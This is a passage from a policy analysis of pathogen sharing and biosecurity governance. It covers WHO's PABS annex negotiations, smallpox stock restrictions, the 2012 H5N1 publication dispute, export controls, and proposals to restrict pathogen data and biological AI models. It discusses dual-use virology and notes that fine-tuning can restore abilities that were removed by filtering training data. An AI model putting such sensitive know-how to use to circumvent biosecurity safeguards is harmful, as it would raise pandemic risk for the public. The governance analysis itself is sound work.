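Under the Federated Model, a researcher studying a new virus would search a central catalogue, which would pass the request to the country or region holding the sequence. The researcher would then run the analysis on that country or region's database and receive only the results. As with hosted access to an AI model, the provider could cut a user off completely, which GISAID cannot do.

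The Africa Group answers concerns about delay by pointing to a European project that links genomic data in 22 countries and can respond to queries in about 5 to 30 minutes. That is fast enough for many purposes, but it doesn't include the time a company takes to accept a contract. It also doesn't show that every country could run a reliable database during an outbreak, and the Africa Group itself asks for money and technical help to build up national laboratories.

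The Hybrid Model has three pathways, which the European Union labels green, orange and red. On green, the recipient accepts a shipping agreement with no benefit-sharing duties. On orange, the recipient also commits to signing a PABS contract later, and on red, the recipient must sign it before getting access. The same three pathways apply to sequence data, except that users on green might only have to click to accept a database's terms.

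A provider country could apparently choose the red pathway and insist on a contract first, but companies would then have a reason to look for a similar virus from a country that had chosen green. Red would therefore be most useful to a country with a virus that nobody else could supply, as Indonesia had in 2007. Orange is also weak as it stands because, as Shashikant and Ramakrishnan point out, the proposal sets no deadline for signing the later contract and no consequence for failing to sign it.

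### When users should start to owe something

Developing countries want users to accept benefit-sharing duties before they get pathogen material, because providers have the most leverage then. The African Group told the assembly in May 2026 that waiting to sign contracts until products existed and were patented was "procrastination". Caribbean governments said that small islands had shared samples and sequences promptly during COVID-19 but were last to get vaccines because they had less money to spend.

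The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, makes the legal version of this argument in *Towards an Operative Pathogen ABS System Implementing the Equal Footing Requirement* (2026). It argues that the annex cannot oblige states to share pathogens while letting users choose whether to accept binding duties. This is a reasonable reading of "equal footing", but Article 12 sets its production targets only for "participating" manufacturers, which suggests that governments expected some companies to stay out. The wording fits an optional contract better than the South Centre allows, though a route that never required anything of commercial users would still be hard to defend as equal.

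The European Union assumes that PABS will not be the only way to obtain a pathogen. During recent Ebola and hantavirus outbreaks, scientists posted sequences on several platforms with different rules, according to Alexandra Finch of the Panel for a Global Public Health Convention. Finch told an interviewer that a hybrid system best suits this way of sharing and might bring in a wider range of benefits. But Finch also wanted enforceable benefit-sharing duties and identifiers that let WHO trace how people use the data, and so was not defending the green pathway as proposed.

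The dispute over registration is probably the easiest of these to settle. GISAID built the world's largest collection of coronavirus genomes while requiring users to identify themselves. Shashikant and Ramakrishnan write that Pathoplexus, a self-described open-access database, reportedly told negotiators that registration did not necessarily conflict with its values. If users are anonymous, WHO would have to find them before it could ask them for anything, and the nearly empty Cali Fund suggests that few would come forward. A ban on downloads is much harder to justify for routine science, because researchers need to combine sequences from many countries with other data.

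Manufacturers worry most about cost and uncertainty. Their federation, IFPMA, asked for easy access to a broad set of pathogens and opposed tracing every sample in its *Statement at the fourth meeting of the open-ended Intergovernmental Working Group* (2025). It argued that rigid duties would discourage companies from developing products against the most dangerous pathogens, which few vaccines and treatments currently target. If companies drop these projects, there will be no new vaccines or treatments from them to share. In July 2026, IFPMA's *Statement on PABS Instrument at the seventh meeting* (2026) added that countries were already moving away from the open systems used in past outbreaks.

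The federation accepts the 20% target but wants companies to be able to meet their obligations through donations, tiered pricing or voluntary licensing. This fits the flexibility governments have already agreed to if it applies only to the 10% above the minimum donation, but it contradicts Article 12, which sets that minimum at 10%, if a company could offer a licence instead of donating any doses. The annex needs to specify which is allowed, because the difference for a manufacturer with 100 million doses is 10 million free doses.

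### The United States and supplies outside the system

The United States, which had moved to leave WHO earlier in 2025, did not take part in the assembly that adopted the Agreement. *Moving the Needle on Pathogen Sharing and Global Health Equity*, from the Hastings Center, an American bioethics institute, called the withdrawal's effect on the Agreement uncertain. Anne-Claire Amprou, the French diplomat who co-chaired the last stage of the talks, listed the withdrawal among the tensions that had disrupted them. There is little evidence that the withdrawal has decided any dispute over the annex, since the main disagreement is between developing countries and the European Union and its allies.

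The American withdrawal from WHO matters more for how the system would work. An American vaccine company could still sign a contract to supply doses to WHO, because the contracts are with manufacturers, not governments. But if the United States stays out of the treaty, it will have no duty under the annex to help those doses leave the country. The Agreement is open to all states, so the United States could join without returning to WHO, though there is no sign that it plans to.

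The United States has also asked for specimens in bilateral health agreements. A country that depends on American health funding may, perhaps rightly, prefer such a deal to a promise of vaccine in a future pandemic. But other poor countries would get nothing from it, whereas doses under PABS would go wherever risk and need were greatest. American laboratories could also obtain the specimens without the conditions in a WHO contract.

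If the annex copied the PIP Framework's rule that WHO's laboratories get priority over bilateral deals, WHO would at least stay informed about new pathogens. But it would still lose leverage when a company can get the same material through such a deal.

### Love's proposal to attach duties to sales

*WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (Love, 2026), a briefing note for the September session, starts from this weak leverage. James Love of Knowledge Ecology International (KEI), a group that campaigns on access to medicines, argues that companies will often be able to get a pathogen or its sequence elsewhere, and will then have little reason to promise WHO a fifth of their production. Samples of the COVID-19 virus were easy to find once it had spread, and he writes that many countries have already signed agreements to share pathogens outside PABS.

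Love also objects that attaching separate conditions to every sequence would make it harder for scientists to combine sequences with clinical records, protein structures and environmental data, as their research requires. Love adds that tracing may fail when a company uses AI to design a vaccine or drug. Training a model on millions of viral sequences adjusts the same shared parameters, so it is usually impossible to prove that one country's sequence led to a particular product.

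Love would instead have governments require any company seeking to register or sell a product for the pandemic to show that it has a binding agreement with WHO that meets the terms of Article 12. This would apply even to companies that had never used PABS material. In the example of two manufacturers with 100 million doses each, if the second company wanted to sell in countries that had joined the treaty, it would need a contract even if it got its virus elsewhere, and WHO's target would rise from 20 million doses to 40 million.

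Pakistan, speaking for WHO's Eastern Mediterranean region, answered the general point about alternative supplies in November, though it didn't name Love. It said that "availability somewhere" was not the same as timely, lawful and traceable access. That is true, and IFPMA's statement confirms that companies value legal certainty. But Pakistan's reply doesn't show that lawful access alone is worth a tenth of a company's output in free doses. Other negotiators have suggested adding research funding, help with clinical trials or an advantage in public procurement as reasons to sign.

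Experience with influenza partly supports both sides. The SMTA2 contracts show that some companies will make promises in exchange for access to a virus. But most flu vaccine manufacturers still need physical viruses, and a company that can work from a published sequence needs WHO much less.

A more serious objection to Love's plan is that it relies on governments to refuse a product during an emergency. While their own citizens were dying of a new virus, few ministers would block a vaccine because its manufacturer had not signed with WHO. According to Love, the opposition comes from countries that don't want to enforce such a rule or don't believe others would. Love concedes that governments might ignore the obligations, as some put national interests first during COVID-19, but argues that the plan would still give WHO more leverage if enough countries applied it.

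The threat would be more credible if governments made it earlier, for example by requiring a WHO agreement before they funded a company's research or signed an advance purchase contract. This would also address part of the African Group's complaint about waiting until products exist. Love suggests institutions that buy for poorer countries could apply the same condition, though they have less influence over companies that can sell everything they make to rich countries.

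Love is right that conditions on sales would secure vaccines better than conditions on access to samples, because a company can find another source for a virus much more easily than it can replace the European Union as a market. The plan does less for countries that want training, credit for their scientists or information about who is using their samples, because those benefits are due long before anyone sells a vaccine, and many research projects never lead to one. Love would allow registration, identifiers and access contracts to continue alongside the new rule, so governments could use both approaches.

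### Biosafety and biosecurity

The Agreement deals with accidents and misuse mainly by referring to other laws. Article 12 requires the annex's system to be consistent with existing national and international rules on biosafety, biosecurity and the export control of pathogens. Another article requires countries to include laboratory safety training and secure transport in their pandemic plans. Article 12 sets no minimum standard for laboratories that receive dangerous pathogens and does not specify who should be refused them.

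IFPMA wants the system to focus on biosafety standards instead of tracing samples. Good standards make an accidental leak less likely, but they don't create a record of where the samples are. Registration and identifiers would help investigators find out who received a pathogen, and the Federated Model's limit on downloads would make it harder for a malicious user to keep a copy of its sequence. Negotiators have discussed these measures mostly as ways to enforce benefit-sharing, but someone planning an attack could accept every benefit-sharing term and still get access.

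In the September debate about when countries must report a new pathogen, many developed countries wanted countries to notify WHO within 24 hours of identifying one with pandemic potential, and to share samples and sequences on request. Ramakrishnan reports that the European Union wanted to prevent countries from withholding reports on the grounds that there was no active risk. Other governments replied that scientists sometimes find such pathogens in remote animal populations, where they pose no immediate danger to people, and that a national risk assessment should come first. Early warning is valuable, but a potential attacker may not yet know about a virus that has never infected a human, so the assessment should consider how widely to share it as well as how quickly.

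## Keeping dangerous material restricted: smallpox stocks and the 2012 bird flu papers

The PIP Framework and the planned PABS system aim to get dangerous viruses to more laboratories. Governments instead restricted access to smallpox, and since the end of 1983 only two laboratories have officially held the virus. In December 2011 American officials also tried to restrict the details of two studies of H5N1 bird flu, but they gave up after just over three months.

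### From 75 laboratories to two

The last natural case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in 1977. Many laboratories still kept the virus (variola), and at first nobody knew how many. *Potential Sources for a Return of Smallpox*, a chapter in WHO's official history of eradication, reports that in 1975 WHO staff wrote to governments and to the directors of 823 virus laboratories, and searched the medical literature for anyone who had published on the virus. They found 75 laboratories with stocks.

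WHO could not order anyone to give up smallpox virus. In May 1976 the World Health Assembly urged laboratories that did not need their stocks to destroy them, and WHO offered to take the material at its collaborating centres in Atlanta and Moscow. By July 1977, 57 laboratories had agreed to destroy or transfer their stocks, which left 18. Many laboratories had kept the virus only to compare it with samples from suspected cases, so they had little use for it once the disease was gone.

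The remaining laboratories took another six years to give up their smallpox stocks. In August 1978, about ten months after the last natural case, an outbreak linked to a laboratory began in Birmingham, England. The publicity changed the minds of several European laboratory directors, and the number of laboratories holding the virus worldwide fell from 13 at the end of 1978 to seven a year later. South Africa's health ministry was among the last to object. It had less reason to object after scientists cloned fragments covering the virus's whole genome. The fragments could not infect anyone but kept much of the virus's value for research.

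By the end of 1983 only the centres in Atlanta and Moscow had known stocks of smallpox virus. The Russian collection moved in 1994 to VECTOR, a state laboratory near Novosibirsk. The Institute of Medicine's *Assessment of Future Scientific Needs for Live Variola Virus* (1999) put the collections at about 450 samples in Atlanta and 120 in Russia.

These totals cover only the stocks that WHO knows about. Some laboratories found the virus in their freezers after telling WHO in good faith that they had none. In 2014 workers at an American facility found 16 forgotten vials, six of which contained live virus, according to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019). One held a previously unknown strain. More seriously, Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, said that the Soviet Union, one of the official custodians, had secretly produced smallpox as a weapon. The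 restrictions removed the virus from ordinary laboratories but relied on trusting the two governments that kept it.

### Inspections and approved research

Scientists may work with live smallpox virus only in the maximum-containment laboratories at the two sites, and only with WHO's permission. An advisory committee with members from every WHO region reviews each proposal, and WHO's secretariat then decides. In 2018 the committee assessed ten ongoing projects, and the secretariat approved them all.

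A May 2007 resolution requires WHO to inspect both sites every two years. The same assembly also adopted a resolution on sharing flu viruses. The inspectors examine the buildings, records and procedures, and question the staff. According to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2016), staff from the other repository attend as observers, so American and Russian scientists see each other's laboratories. WHO publishes the reports after removing sensitive details.

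The inspections have sometimes been late. WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections* lists none at VECTOR between February 2019 and October 2023. But they have continued despite very bad relations between Russia and the United States. Inspectors visited VECTOR in November 2025 and the CDC in Atlanta the following spring. WHO (2026) reports that they found nothing in Atlanta that needed immediate correction. The United States had by then moved to leave WHO, so its decision to admit them is good evidence that the arrangement has support beyond WHO's formal authority.

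No laboratory except the two repositories may hold more than 20% of the smallpox virus's genome. Under terms from 1994, laboratories that receive cloned fragments of its DNA may not pass them to third parties, which is stricter than the PIP Framework's rule that the next recipient must sign a contract. In 2016 the advisory committee revised the rules, which now prohibit genetic engineering of the virus and any attempt to make live virus from DNA. However, these are recommendations, and WHO relies on governments to put them into national law.

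### Four decades of postponed destruction

WHO's experts expected to destroy the last smallpox stocks within a few years. In March 1986 their committee recommended doing so in October 1987. In 1994 it voted unanimously for destruction, and most members favoured June 1996, but the World Health Assembly postponed the date to June 1999. The assembly then allowed the laboratories to keep the virus until 2002 at the latest, according to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2003). In 2002 it passed another resolution, which extended this "temporary" retention without setting a new date.

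Countries that had suffered from smallpox most recently tended to want the remaining virus stocks destroyed early, because any stock could leak. Some scientists replied that they could still learn from the virus how such diseases work in humans. In 1995 civilian advisers to the American government supported eventual destruction, but worried that terrorists or hostile governments might have unregistered stocks. They wanted to wait for research on drugs, vaccines and animal models. They wrote that if the government could not give this work enough priority to finish it in three to five years, neither the research nor the virus was needed.

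By 2011 the United States and Russia were defending their smallpox stocks in a World Health Assembly discussion that the newspaper Dawn called "stormy". Governments reaffirmed that the virus should eventually be destroyed but still could not agree on a date. Possession mattered more than the wording of a resolution, as it had with Indonesia's flu samples, because nobody could destroy the stocks without American and Russian cooperation.

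The research contributed to tecovirimat, the first drug for smallpox, which American regulators approved in 2018. That year most of the advisory committee saw no need for live virus in vaccine research beyond the studies already approved, and members disagreed about whether diagnostic tests required it. Most still wanted it for developing antiviral drugs. Russia approved another drug in 2022. Even so, in November 2024 the committee recommended that both laboratories continue developing more, according to a 2025 WHO progress report. A medical reason for this was that a few patients taking long courses of tecovirimat for mpox, a related disease, had developed resistant infections. Some smallpox drugs and vaccines also work against mpox.

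The World Health Assembly made its most recent decision on the smallpox virus in 2024, and both accounts of it let the laboratories keep the virus. According to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*, the assembly "endorsed" keeping it and will review the question in 2029 or sooner. The progress report uses weaker language: member states "noted" that research should continue and that everyone should have access to its benefits.

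The People's Health Movement (PHM), a network of health activists, still wants the stocks destroyed. PHM's *Smallpox eradication* points out that inspectors keep finding things to improve, so the repositories are not free of risk. But the argument for destruction has weakened, because destroying the samples would no longer guarantee that the virus was gone.

### A restricted virus with a public genome

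The complete genome of one smallpox strain was in GenBank by 1999, and more than 45 smallpox genomes were public by 2015. Anyone can read the whole sequence without giving a name, but a laboratory that obtains physical DNA for more than a fifth of the genome breaks WHO's rules.

In 2015 WHO asked scientists what synthetic biology meant for the smallpox stocks. They concluded that recreating the virus had become possible, so WHO's *The Independent Advisory Group on Public Health Implications of Synthetic Biology Technology* (2015) warned that destroying the samples could be reversed. It added that somebody trying to make the virus might not know or care about WHO's rules. Two years later an American company announced that a Canadian scientist had synthesised horsepox, a relative of smallpox. *The De Novo Synthesis of Horsepox Virus* (2017) argues that this brought the return of smallpox a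 step closer.

Publishing the sequences was less careless than it may now appear. Laboratories use genetic differences to distinguish smallpox from mpox and other relatives, and much of the sequencing was done before it was practical to synthesize such a large virus. PHM reports that the advisory committee has itself recommended making genome sequences public, evidently because it thought the benefits worth the risk, so their availability is not only the result of a 1990s mistake that nobody could undo.

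Control has therefore shifted from the sequence to the work of turning it into a virus. In 2015, the scientists suggested guidance to help companies that sell DNA screen orders for smallpox fragments. This screening can stop some attempts even when the sequence is public, but someone who downloads hazardous model weights doesn't need to place an order that could be screened.

### The call to redact two H5N1 papers

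In September 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta about experiments at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam that had modified the H5N1 bird flu virus in ways that made it spread more easily between mammals. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who worked in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had done similar work on H5N1. Both had US government funding. Fouchier submitted his paper to Science, and Kawaoka submitted his to Nature.

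The American government asked an advisory panel, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), to review the manuscripts. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) explains that the board had no legal power over publication. In December it recommended that the journals publish the papers without the details that someone could misuse. Authorised researchers would still receive the full results, according to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*. According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, the board's chair said that the board did not want to withhold information from people with a legitimate need for it, or let the United States dominate a global issue.

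In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause in this type of research, which eventually lasted about a year. Experts at a WHO meeting in Geneva on 16 and 17 February agreed that research on how H5N1 spreads should continue because it could help reduce the danger of a pandemic, according to The Poultry Site's *Consensus Reached over H5N1 Research at WHO Meeting* (2012). The meeting led to a letter in which 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication.

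The American government then asked the board to consider revised manuscripts. On 30 March the board reversed its advice, voting unanimously to publish one paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish the other. CIDRAP's *WHO offers some guidance on risky H5N1 studies* records that the papers appeared in May and June.

### Why nobody built a selective-access system

The board's official reason was that the revised papers seemed less dangerous than the first versions. Ken Berns, a board member, gave a more practical reason in *One Study, Two Paths*. The board had learned that there was no good international mechanism for sending the details to those who needed them, and that "no agency was willing to take it on". Both reasons probably mattered. The distribution problem applied to both papers, so the vote on the second would be hard to explain by that problem alone.

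A working system would have required somebody to keep the full manuscripts, decide which scientists could read them, and respond if a reader passed them on. An American list of trusted laboratories would not have been enough, because the people with the best claim to see the results included those monitoring H5N1 in countries where it was infecting poultry and people. A government agency would have had little to gain from taking the job, and would have been blamed if the manuscripts leaked or if it refused a scientist who turned out to need the information.

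WHO was the obvious candidate to decide who could read the results, but it also had obligations under the PIP Framework. The framework was only seven months old when WHO declared that the research could undermine it (*WHO concerned that new H5N1 influenza research could undermine the 2011 pandemic*, 2012). Fouchier's team had used a virus collected in Indonesia in 2005, and Indonesia had already objected to how foreign laboratories treated its scientists. If foreign officials had decided which Indonesians could read the results, other governments would have had a new reason to withhold samples.

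Indonesia probably had no legal right to the full paper. The virus had left the country years before the PIP Framework's contracts existed, and the Framework does not bind states. Its duties, including involving scientists from the originating laboratory, mattered more as a promise, and breaking it so soon would have hurt WHO. In its March findings, the board also gave weight to international cooperation on influenza, which it thought depended on the free sharing of information. The virus's Indonesian origin therefore made selective access harder to defend, but there is no good evidence that it decided the outcome.

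Smallpox stocks were easier to restrict than the bird flu papers because few people needed the virus. Once the disease was gone, a laboratory could give up its samples without harming any patients, and cloned DNA was enough for much of the remaining research. H5N1 was still spreading, so any restriction on the papers risked keeping useful information from people trying to detect a pandemic.

Laboratories could also prove that they had given up a physical stock. In January 2014, for example, South Africa destroyed its cloned smallpox fragments in front of WHO staff and other witnesses. Scientists who had read the H5N1 manuscripts couldn't forget what they had learned, and nobody could check that every copy of a file had been deleted. Fouchier had also presented his work in Malta before the board reviewed it.

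WHO had years to reduce the number of smallpox stocks, and it already had collaborating centres willing to store the virus. The board was trying to design a new international system while two journals waited to publish. More time might have produced an agency to hold the H5N1 details, so the failure in 2012 doesn't prove that selective access to information is impossible. But WHO had both time and an established institution, and it still left the smallpox genome public while restricting the virus, which suggests that these are not enough to keep information restricted.

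American policy afterwards focused on research not yet done. In February 2013 the health department adopted criteria for funding experiments that might make H5N1 more transmissible. A project had to address an important public health question that no safer method could answer, and its safety and security risks had to be manageable. The department also had to expect that researchers would share the results broadly. Under this approach, officials who expected a result to be too dangerous to publish should refuse to fund the experiment. Epstein points out that such policies, including the 2024 version, covered only government-funded research, so a private company could avoid them.

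### The Dutch export licence

The Dutch government had a legal power that the American board lacked. On 7 March 2012 the health minister, Edith Schippers, told parliament that Fouchier needed an export licence to send detailed information about the virus outside the European Union, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* (2012). Officials saw the licence as the only instrument available, according to Dutch slides published by the United Nations' disarmament office, UNODA (2021).

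Fouchier applied for the export licence under protest. Publishing without one could have meant up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). The government granted the licence in April, and Erasmus challenged the requirement in court.

In September 2013 a district court ruled for the government. Similar H5N1 studies in the Netherlands would also need a permit before publication, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*. An appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the ruling in 2015, on 22 June according to UNODA's slides but on 15 July according to Arms Control Law. The judges held that there had been no case to decide, since Fouchier had applied for a licence and received it. They did not settle whether a government may require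 a licence for a scientific paper.

The licence could delay or prevent publication, but it was poorly suited to giving only selected people access. Fouchier did not need one to send the details to colleagues elsewhere in the European Union. Once the government allowed publication in an international journal, it had no control over who read the paper. A government could in principle license individual recipients instead, but it would have to vet foreign scientists one by one, the job no American agency wanted. Export controls on model weights raise some of the same problems.

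### Non-transfer, peaceful exchange and the Australia Group

The European Union's list of controlled pathogens follows the lists of the Australia Group, an informal arrangement through which 42 countries and the European Union coordinate export controls. The group began in 1985, after Iraq used chemical weapons, and later extended its lists to pathogens, toxins and equipment such as large fermenters. Members make their own licensing decisions. If one refuses an export, the others are expected to consult it before approving essentially the same sale, to keep a refused buyer from simply turning to another member.

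Members justify these controls by citing the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that has banned biological weapons since 1975. Article III bars states from transferring banned agents or equipment "to any recipient whatsoever" or helping anyone acquire them. Article X requires states to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and scientific information for peaceful purposes, and to avoid hampering one another's economic and technological development.

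These duties are compatible in principle, because the treaty bans agents and equipment according to their purpose. A fermenter falls under Article X if it is used to make vaccine and under Article III if it is used in a weapons factory. But an exporter has to judge the purpose in advance. The convention has no inspectors to check how buyers use equipment, and no body that routinely reviews refusals. Each exporting state therefore decides for itself how much risk to accept, and if it wrongly refuses a sale, a legitimate buyer goes without the equipment.

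Many developing states object to this. Iran, Cuba and Pakistan have been among the most outspoken, and the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of mostly developing countries, has made similar complaints. They argue that a small group of mostly rich states writes lists outside the treaty and uses them against countries that have also renounced biological weapons. They want rules that all parties negotiate, with a way to challenge a refusal. *One Study, Two Paths* raised a related concern about the H5N1 papers, warning that controls on research could undermine international cooperation under the convention.

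Australia Group members reply that they use export controls to comply with Article III, and that they rarely refuse an export. They can also cite UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which since 2004 has required every state to maintain export controls on materials related to biological weapons. The resolution is a strong argument for having controls, but a weaker one for letting a self-selected group write the common lists. Members keep their refusal notices confidential, so outsiders cannot easily check how often the controls stop a dangerous sale or obstruct a vaccine project.

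Negotiators came closest to a common system in the 1990s, when they began work on a protocol that would have added declarations and inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. Developing countries wanted it to strengthen Article X and limit export controls among parties. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, partly because it feared the protocol would weaken those controls. India, which had long criticized export-control groups that excluded it, joined one of them, the Australia Group, in January 2018.

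## Biological AI models and the pathogen data that trains them

American officials tried to restrict the H5N1 papers in 2011 because they were worried about what a scientist could learn from reading them. Pathogen data is now also used to train AI models that predict how a virus will behave or propose new genetic sequences. To prevent misuse of such a model, a government can restrict access to the model, the data needed to build it, or both.

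### What biological AI models do

A biological AI model learns patterns from biological data much as a chatbot learns them from text. The Arc Institute, an American research organisation, trained its model Evo 2 on more than 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA and RNA, according to Drug Discovery News' *AI model trained on 100,000 species*. By repeatedly predicting the next letter in a sequence, the model learns patterns that evolution has left in genomes, and can then estimate whether a mutation is likely to matter. Other models predict the shapes of proteins or design new ones.

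Most biological AI models have little to do with pathogens. *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a survey by the research group Epoch AI, covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. About half design proteins or small molecules such as drugs. A smaller group predicts the properties of pathogens, such as how easily a virus spreads or whether it resists a drug. This information is useful to vaccine developers studying an emerging virus, but also to someone trying to make a virus more dangerous.

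Biosecurity researchers worry most about models that could predict or design more transmissible versions of viruses with pandemic potential. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) explains that a shortage of functional data limits these models. Functional data records what a virus does, such as which cells it infects, and is much harder to produce than a sequence.

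Specialised models also take skill to operate, but this obstacle is shrinking. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, reports that general-purpose AI agents can already choose and run some biological tools in tests.

Most biological models have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters, so nearly all of them would have fallen below the size threshold in the American government's 2023 definition. Epoch AI thinks progress depends more on good data than on computing power, which is a good reason to consider controlling the data.

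### Leaving viruses out of the training data

Some developers already leave data they consider risky out of training. EvolutionaryScale excluded viral proteins from the training data for the open-weight version of its protein model, ESM3. The Arc Institute excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi, from the training data for Evo 2. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that both models did worse on tasks involving the excluded viruses.

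Fine-tuning can restore some of the missing ability. Some of the same researchers fine-tuned Evo 2 on sequences from viruses that infect humans. The model became better at predicting other human viruses it had not seen, and at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. The researchers compared it with the original Evo 2, so the result doesn't show whether fine-tuning restores all of the missing ability.

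According to *Responsible AI in biotechnology*, some experts doubt that leaving out pathogen data limits dangerous abilities much, because design methods often rely on unrelated or widely available data. The results for ESM3 and Evo 2 suggest that leaving it out does have an effect. But the effect may not last if the developer publishes the weights and anyone can download the missing sequences from a public archive. Private companies and governments may also hold their own data, and *The time window before biological AI spreads* warns that outsiders cannot easily judge what a model trained on such data could do.

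### The five Biosecurity Data Levels

Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want to control access to the most hazardous data before developers can train on it. Their proposal grew out of a meeting for the fiftieth anniversary of the Asilomar conference on genetic engineering (Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield 2026, on the podcast *Scaling Laws*). More than 100 researchers at the meeting endorsed data controls. The proposal has five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs).

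| Level | What it holds | Proposed controls |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | All other biological data | None, apart from optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | Sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs, download limits and checks for unusual activity |
| BDL-2 | Data on how viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive in the environment or evade detection | Accredited users with hardware keys; watermarks to trace leaks |
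| BDL-3 | Data on what makes viruses that infect humans transmissible, severe, or resistant to immunity and drugs | Approval of the intended use; work inside a secure research environment |
| BDL-4 | Data on variants that are more transmissible, more severe or better at escaping immunity than known natural strains | Screening in advance; a secure environment with the closest monitoring |

In a secure research environment, scientists send their code to the data and take away only results that have passed a check. OpenSAFELY, which gives researchers access to English health records, works this way. For the most hazardous data, the environment would also stop users from exporting the weights of models they trained there. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that the existing examples do not involve large AI training runs, and that watermarks that survive editing or laboratory work are still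 hard to make.

The framework would apply only to newly created data, so the smallpox genomes in GenBank would stay public. Bloomfield and colleagues expect the "vast majority" of biological data to fall under BDL-0, though they don't give a percentage. Jaime Yassif, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, argues that trying to withdraw published data would probably fail and would harm the public health systems that use it. Yassif adds that most of the data needed for future biological models doesn't exist yet.

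Restricting only new data makes the plan much more practical, but it relies on the assumption that functional data matters most. If models can learn dangerous abilities from sequences alone, the millions of sequences already online may be enough to train them. Bloomfield and colleagues note that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences without functional data, and say the framework would need revision if this approach proved powerful enough.

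One proposal is for the United States Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write rules on pathogen data. Scientists would get decisions by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal. The rules would cover privately funded research, which American policies on dangerous experiments have left out. Other countries with major biology laboratories would need similar rules, or researchers could produce and publish the data in countries without restrictions.

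### NTI's rules for access to the models

NTI's plan for finished models, *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), proposes four risk levels. Access would be easier for people who use a model through its developer's servers than for people who download it.

| Risk level | Example | Who may obtain the full model | Who may use it through a server |
|---|---|---|---|
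| 1, very low | A model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A general model of proteins or genomes, without experimental validation | Identified, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | A model that designs gene-therapy viruses able to evade existing immunity | Identified, legitimate users with a reason | Identified, legitimate users |
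| 4, high | A model trained on high-risk pathogen genomes and validated with new experimental data | Identified, legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Identified, legitimate users with a reason |

Anyone downloading a level 2 model would need a working email address or phone number and a connection to a relevant institution or group. For level 3, the developer would also confirm the person's identity, for example by video call or an official document, and look for publications or other evidence of scientific work. For level 4, the developer would check the project plans, perhaps by looking at grant documents or contacting a colleague. Licences for level 3 and 4 models would forbid users from passing the models on, much as WHO's 1994 terms did for fragments of smallpox DNA.

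These tests favour scientists at established institutions. A researcher at a new laboratory in a poorer country may have few publications and no institutional email address. Carter and Butchello would accept other reasonable evidence, and one of the experts they interviewed wanted a person rather than software to review applications. They also argue that hosted access can reach more scientists than open weights, because users need less expertise and no powerful computers of their own.

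Some developers already use parts of this approach. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of its protein model AlphaFold 3 through a server, but provides the weights only to users with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation. Microsoft and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science recently set up tiered access to data and tools from a study of weaknesses in DNA-order screening. This is encouraging because American officials could not find an organisation to manage such access to the H5N1 papers in 2012, but the Microsoft arrangement covers only one study.

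*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance*, a 2026 article by a University of Virginia academic who serves on promotion committees, objects that these committees reward scientists for publishing code and weights, and that most would give little credit for a managed release. A laboratory would also have to keep the service running for years. Since universities produce most published biological models, NTI's plan probably needs funders to pay for shared platforms, as Carter and Butchello recommend.

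### How many models have safeguards

Epoch AI found documented safeguards in only 3.2% of the 1,196 models. Many of these were the most advanced general-purpose language models, 95% of which had safeguards. Among the rest, the share was 1.4%, or about 17 models. About a third of those 17 filtered their training data, but users may be able to undo this safeguard by fine-tuning if the weights are public.

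Developers had released the weights of about 23% of all the models and offered 3.8% only through a programming interface on their servers. Epoch AI searched the papers with software and checked every reported safeguard by hand, so it may have missed some safeguards but is unlikely to have overcounted them.

Many biological models pose little risk and would need no restrictions under NTI's plan, so the low percentage is less alarming than it looks. A better measure would be the share of high-risk models with safeguards that withstand a determined user. Still, only 2.5% of the models had a documented risk assessment before release, so most developers have not shown that their models are harmless.

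### Data controls and the duty to share

Open-science rules and the planned PABS system both favour sharing pathogen sequences widely, while BDL-1 would put controls on new sequences from any virus that infects humans or animals. These controls would conflict only slightly with GISAID's practice, since it already registers its users, but GenBank and its partner archives would have to end anonymous access to new viral sequences. Restrictions would also slow useful work, since the US National Academies expect biological AI to keep depending on large datasets (*The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, 2025).

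The higher levels could affect influenza surveillance more seriously. Read literally, BDL-3 covers the results of ferret and drug-resistance tests at WHO's collaborating centres. WHO's experts need these results to choose vaccine strains, and cannot wait for a board to approve each use. Bloomfield and colleagues call their categories preliminary and want the final rules to specify virus families and quantities of data, so an exemption is still possible.

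They would lift the restrictions for a pathogen that is causing a significant, ongoing outbreak. This exception is sensible, but sharing may be most useful earlier. When China posted its first H7N9 sequences in 2013, it was unclear whether the virus would cause a significant outbreak. Governments would also need to write the exception and decide who can invoke it before an emergency, which Brazil had not done before Zika.

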